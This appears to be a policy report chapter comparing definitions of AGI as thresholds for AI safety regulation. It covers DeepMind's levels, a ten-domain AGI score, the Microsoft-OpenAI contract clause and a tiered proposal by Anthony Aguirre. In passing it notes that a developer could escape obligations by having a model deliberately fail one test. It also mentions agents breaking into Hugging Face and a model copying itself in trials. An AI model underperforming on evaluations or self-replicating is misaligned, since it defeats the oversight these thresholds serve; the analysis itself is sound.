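Developers' screens mostly compare a new model with other models, such as the last one they tested or the best one from a year ago. A cutoff could instead compare models with people. Human ability changes slowly, so the cutoff wouldn't move when a better model came out, and most people have a rough idea of what human-level ability means. AI at that level is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Using AGI as a cutoff requires deciding which people to compare a model with, on which tasks, and on how many of those tasks the model must match them.

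### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI. Under one, the leading chatbots of mid-2023 already counted as AGI because they could do so many things. Another, from OpenAI's charter, reserved the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A law that used the term "AGI" without defining it could therefore have covered every leading chatbot of 2023 or none of them, depending on which definition was applied.

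Morris and colleagues replaced the single word with a grid. One side is generality. A system is either narrow or general, and a general one can do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new skills. The other side is performance, which has five levels above ordinary software:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
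- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The percentiles are relative to people who have the skill, so the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore match the typical programmer at programming and the typical translator at translating, which is more than any one person can do.

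Morris and colleagues assigned a system the level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, but they did not list the tasks or give a number for "most". In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals Emerging overall, because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system that was Competent at 51 tasks out of 100 would count as a Competent AGI however badly it did on the other 49. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which builds on the levels, describes the stage that language models had reached as hard to pinpoint. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality should not have only two values and proposed five levels.

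Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) presents a more detailed method. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty.

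The result is a profile with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues single out systems that beat the median person in all ten faculties, and systems that reach the 99th percentile in all ten. Even the median cutoff is harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would meet it.

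The method is not ready for use in a rule. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also avoid requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate, a problem that also affects the Superhuman level in the 2023 grid.

### Ten domains at 10% each

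*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and its method produces a single number. Like the EU's four-domain test, the method starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten machine domains from the rest.

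Each domain is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics gives two points each to arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Reasoning gives four points to induction, two each to deduction and understanding other people's minds, and one each to planning and adapting to unstated rules. Each ability has a task description with examples, but no fixed set of questions. Graders use the best tests available to decide how many points the model has earned, then add them up, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

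| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, neither of which GPT-4 could do in this assessment. These abilities help a system resemble a person but are much less relevant to most of the dangers that safety rules are meant to prevent.

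*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, argues that it helps to take the domains from a theory that scorers cannot revise to suit a result. But it finds that the weights, how human tests are adapted to machines and how scores are combined are still matters of choice, and that these choices could decide the verdict.

Graders can also disagree, and someone must grade each new model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November paper on human-AI coevolution still used the 2025 table. A regulator that adopted the score now would have to grade 2026 models itself.

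### How a zero disappears into the average

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next, but its total score of 57 does not show this. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term storage and be severely limited by a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

A cutoff of 100% avoids this problem, because a model can reach it only with full marks in every domain. If a regulator picks a lower cutoff, a model can pass without full marks in every domain. Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, so a model that scores 95 must have at least half marks in each, but a model can score 90 with a zero in one domain, or 57 with zeros in four.

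Fourati recalculated the published scores with stricter means, using a version in which GPT-5 totals 58. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16, its harmonic mean is 0, and its average over the whole range of means is 24. GPT-4's scores on the same three measures are 0, 0 and 7. GPT-5's geometric mean depends heavily on the tiny number Fourati substitutes for a zero. It would be about 8 if that number were a thousand times smaller, and about 32 if it were a thousand times larger.

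Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on long-term storage and matched GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55 instead of 16. Whether a model met a legal cutoff based on the geometric mean could therefore depend almost entirely on whether graders thought it had a little long-term memory or none.

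*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scale. A system's score in each family of skills is its worst result on any of that family's test batteries, and the system reaches a level only if its score in every family meets that level's threshold. With five families of four batteries each, one low result out of 20 would keep a system from reaching a level. This rule is reasonable for deciding when to announce AGI, but if it were used to trigger safety obligations, a developer could avoid them by deliberately failing one battery.

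These definitions also differ on whether tools count. Developers can make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a very long text or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Testing the whole system is better for a safety rule, because someone who misuses the system will have the tools too.

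### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and for years important rights under their agreement lasted only until AGI. The financial press reported that the two companies had a monetary definition of AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes it as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI, while Hendrycks and colleagues put the figure at $100 billion in profit. A company can have that much revenue and still lose money. Both versions measure financial results rather than ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

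In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. According to Microsoft (2025), these terms depended on the outcome:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service as the host for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
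- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies said only that these thresholds were significantly larger than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

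The panel was a sensible addition because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Under a safety law, a finding of AGI would bring the developer new duties, so it would have a reason not to declare AGI. A panel that could act only after a declaration might then never have anything to verify. Such a panel would need the power to open a case itself, as the EU's scientific panel can by sending the Commission an alert.

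In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes in a history of the clause, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged. They then amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". None of the announced terms depends on AGI.

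Two companies with expert lawyers and direct access to the models thus chose fixed dates and a cap instead of a definition of human-level AI. This is only modest evidence against such definitions, because OpenAI also gained the right to sell through any cloud provider, and a safety regulator need not value certainty as much as a business does. One idea from the October version is worth keeping for safety rules. A duty could begin when a panel verified a level of ability or on a set date, whichever came first, so that a dispute over the definition could not postpone it forever.

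### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre doubts that "human level" describes anything. People differ enormously at any given task, and an AI can be far above them in some abilities while it is far below them in others. He reads AGI as autonomous general intelligence and argues that the danger lies in the combination of those three properties. In his terms:

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight.
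- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and a significant ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks it does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, GPT-4 only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, only in intelligence. MuZero, a system that learns to play games, is strong in both generality and intelligence. The number of strong properties sets the tier of regulation:

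| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved evidence of safety and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
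| 4 | Also over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The top-tier ban would last until an international agreement lifted the cap. The proposal's website, *Keep The Future Human*, says more strongly that no one should build systems with all three properties until their security can be guaranteed.

Because the tiers count properties, a company can reach a lower tier by leaving one out. This is much less of a weakness than it would be for a benchmark score, because removing a model's autonomy makes it safer, while making a dangerous model fail a science test on purpose leaves it dangerous. Aguirre also uses liability to encourage developers to leave a property out. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for harm even without negligence, and developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would be exempt from this rule.

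Other people can restore a model's autonomy by putting it inside software that lets it act repeatedly. Aguirre anticipates this and counts a system as passive only if modest modification would not give it much ability to act. Few general models would now count as passive under that test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were clearly autonomous, and the leading models of 2026 are general and match experts at many tasks. They probably belong in the third tier, though a developer could dispute this by citing Hong's finding that none of six models met an employer's standard on real work. Settling such a case would require defining "strong" with a test and a numerical threshold.

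The compute caps do not depend on these judgements. Aguirre counts training compute more strictly than EU and California law, because a distilled model's total would include the training of the larger model it learned from. The cap on running speed is harder to interpret. He estimates that a system like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to produce text at human speed, while OpenAI's o3 used about 10^20 to solve visual puzzles as fast as a person. The cap would therefore allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies of the older system to work at human speed, but roughly one copy of the newer system.

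*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and concludes that enforcement is weakest against hidden computing sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Aguirre's proposal includes none of the methods the paper lists for finding hidden sites.

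Satellites cannot reliably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but this matters little at his chosen cap of 10^27 FLOP, because the site would need more than six years to reach it at half the chips' peak speed. The same site would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks, so it could produce dangerous abilities if better algorithms made them possible with that much compute.

### When every AI is "super intelligence"

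On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that adopted the name "super intelligence" for AI. The order defines the term to mean the same as "artificial intelligence", so it covers spam filters as well as the strongest models. The US government has urged other countries to do the same. In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee used "advanced intelligence technologies" instead of either term.

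The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio uses "super intelligent" for AI that is smarter than people across the board, a level no system has reached. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, argues that if every AI system is already super intelligent, the term can no longer mark the point at which stronger systems need closer checks.

The order has little legal effect for now, because existing laws rely on compute, revenue or written descriptions of capability, and it does not change any of them. But it complicates future agreements. Anyone who drafts a treaty with a stricter tier for superintelligent systems will have to define the tier in other words, or risk American officials reading it as a rule for all AI. "AGI" had already lost much of its precision, as the nine definitions in the 2023 review show. A rule can avoid both problems by giving its threshold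 a plain label, such as "level 3", and defining that label entirely by the test.

Bello also argues that careful wording is not enough if developers can change it. Anthropic once set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups make them. In April 2026 it acknowledged that its new model met this description on a very literal reading, but said the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May.

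Measurement can also fail. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University concluded that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a red line for self-replication, and Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that none had. Leaders from 29 countries and the European Commission have called for an institution that could bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but the governments would first have to resolve such disagreements by agreeing on a threshold and a test.

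### Whose performance should be the yardstick

Burnell and colleagues compare AI with adults who finished secondary school, Hendrycks and colleagues with one well-educated adult, and Morris and colleagues with people skilled at each task. Aguirre defines full AGI as matching top experts in essentially everything, a level he acknowledges no human has reached. A system could meet the lowest of these standards long before the highest.

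The right comparison group depends on the harm. If the worry is that a leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI, the AI should be compared with the people who now do those jobs, and matching the median worker may be enough to make this possible. For biological weapons, novices who have the model's help should be compared with novices who don't. For the limits OpenAI wants on AI's intelligence relative to people, the test should be whether the experts who supervise AI can still follow its work. A national average of adults would be a poor benchmark in all three cases.

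Human baselines also take work to maintain. A sample of 1,000 people includes only about ten above the 99th percentile, so the top of the scale is based on very few results, as in the human-normed scales of the European four-domain proposal. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same access to external tools. If the people's tools included AI, the human baseline would rise as the models improved, and the cutoff would lose the stability that made it attractive.

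### Whether human-level breadth tracks danger

Hendrycks and colleagues list dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or acquire resources and defend their own existence. Events have supported the idea that some could arrive before AGI. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was over hacking, and the small open model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' trials was far from human-level breadth.

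The ten-domain score would give little warning of abilities such as hacking and self-replication. Planning is worth one point out of 100, while speed and hearing are worth ten each. According to the review of AGI definitions, the score leaves out autonomous action, which is one of Aguirre's three properties and the one most needed for self-replication. A model with no hearing and no long-term memory would lose 20 points but could still break into a server.

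Human-level breadth is more relevant to the replacement of workers, because a government or company can do without its staff only if AI can do nearly all their tasks. Comparing AI with one person can still be misleading because, as Aguirre points out, AI does not tire, can run faster than people and can be copied along with everything it has learned. A system slightly worse than the median clerk at every task would not be an AGI on any of these definitions, but if 10,000 copies of it cost less to run than the clerks' wages, it could still replace most of the clerks.
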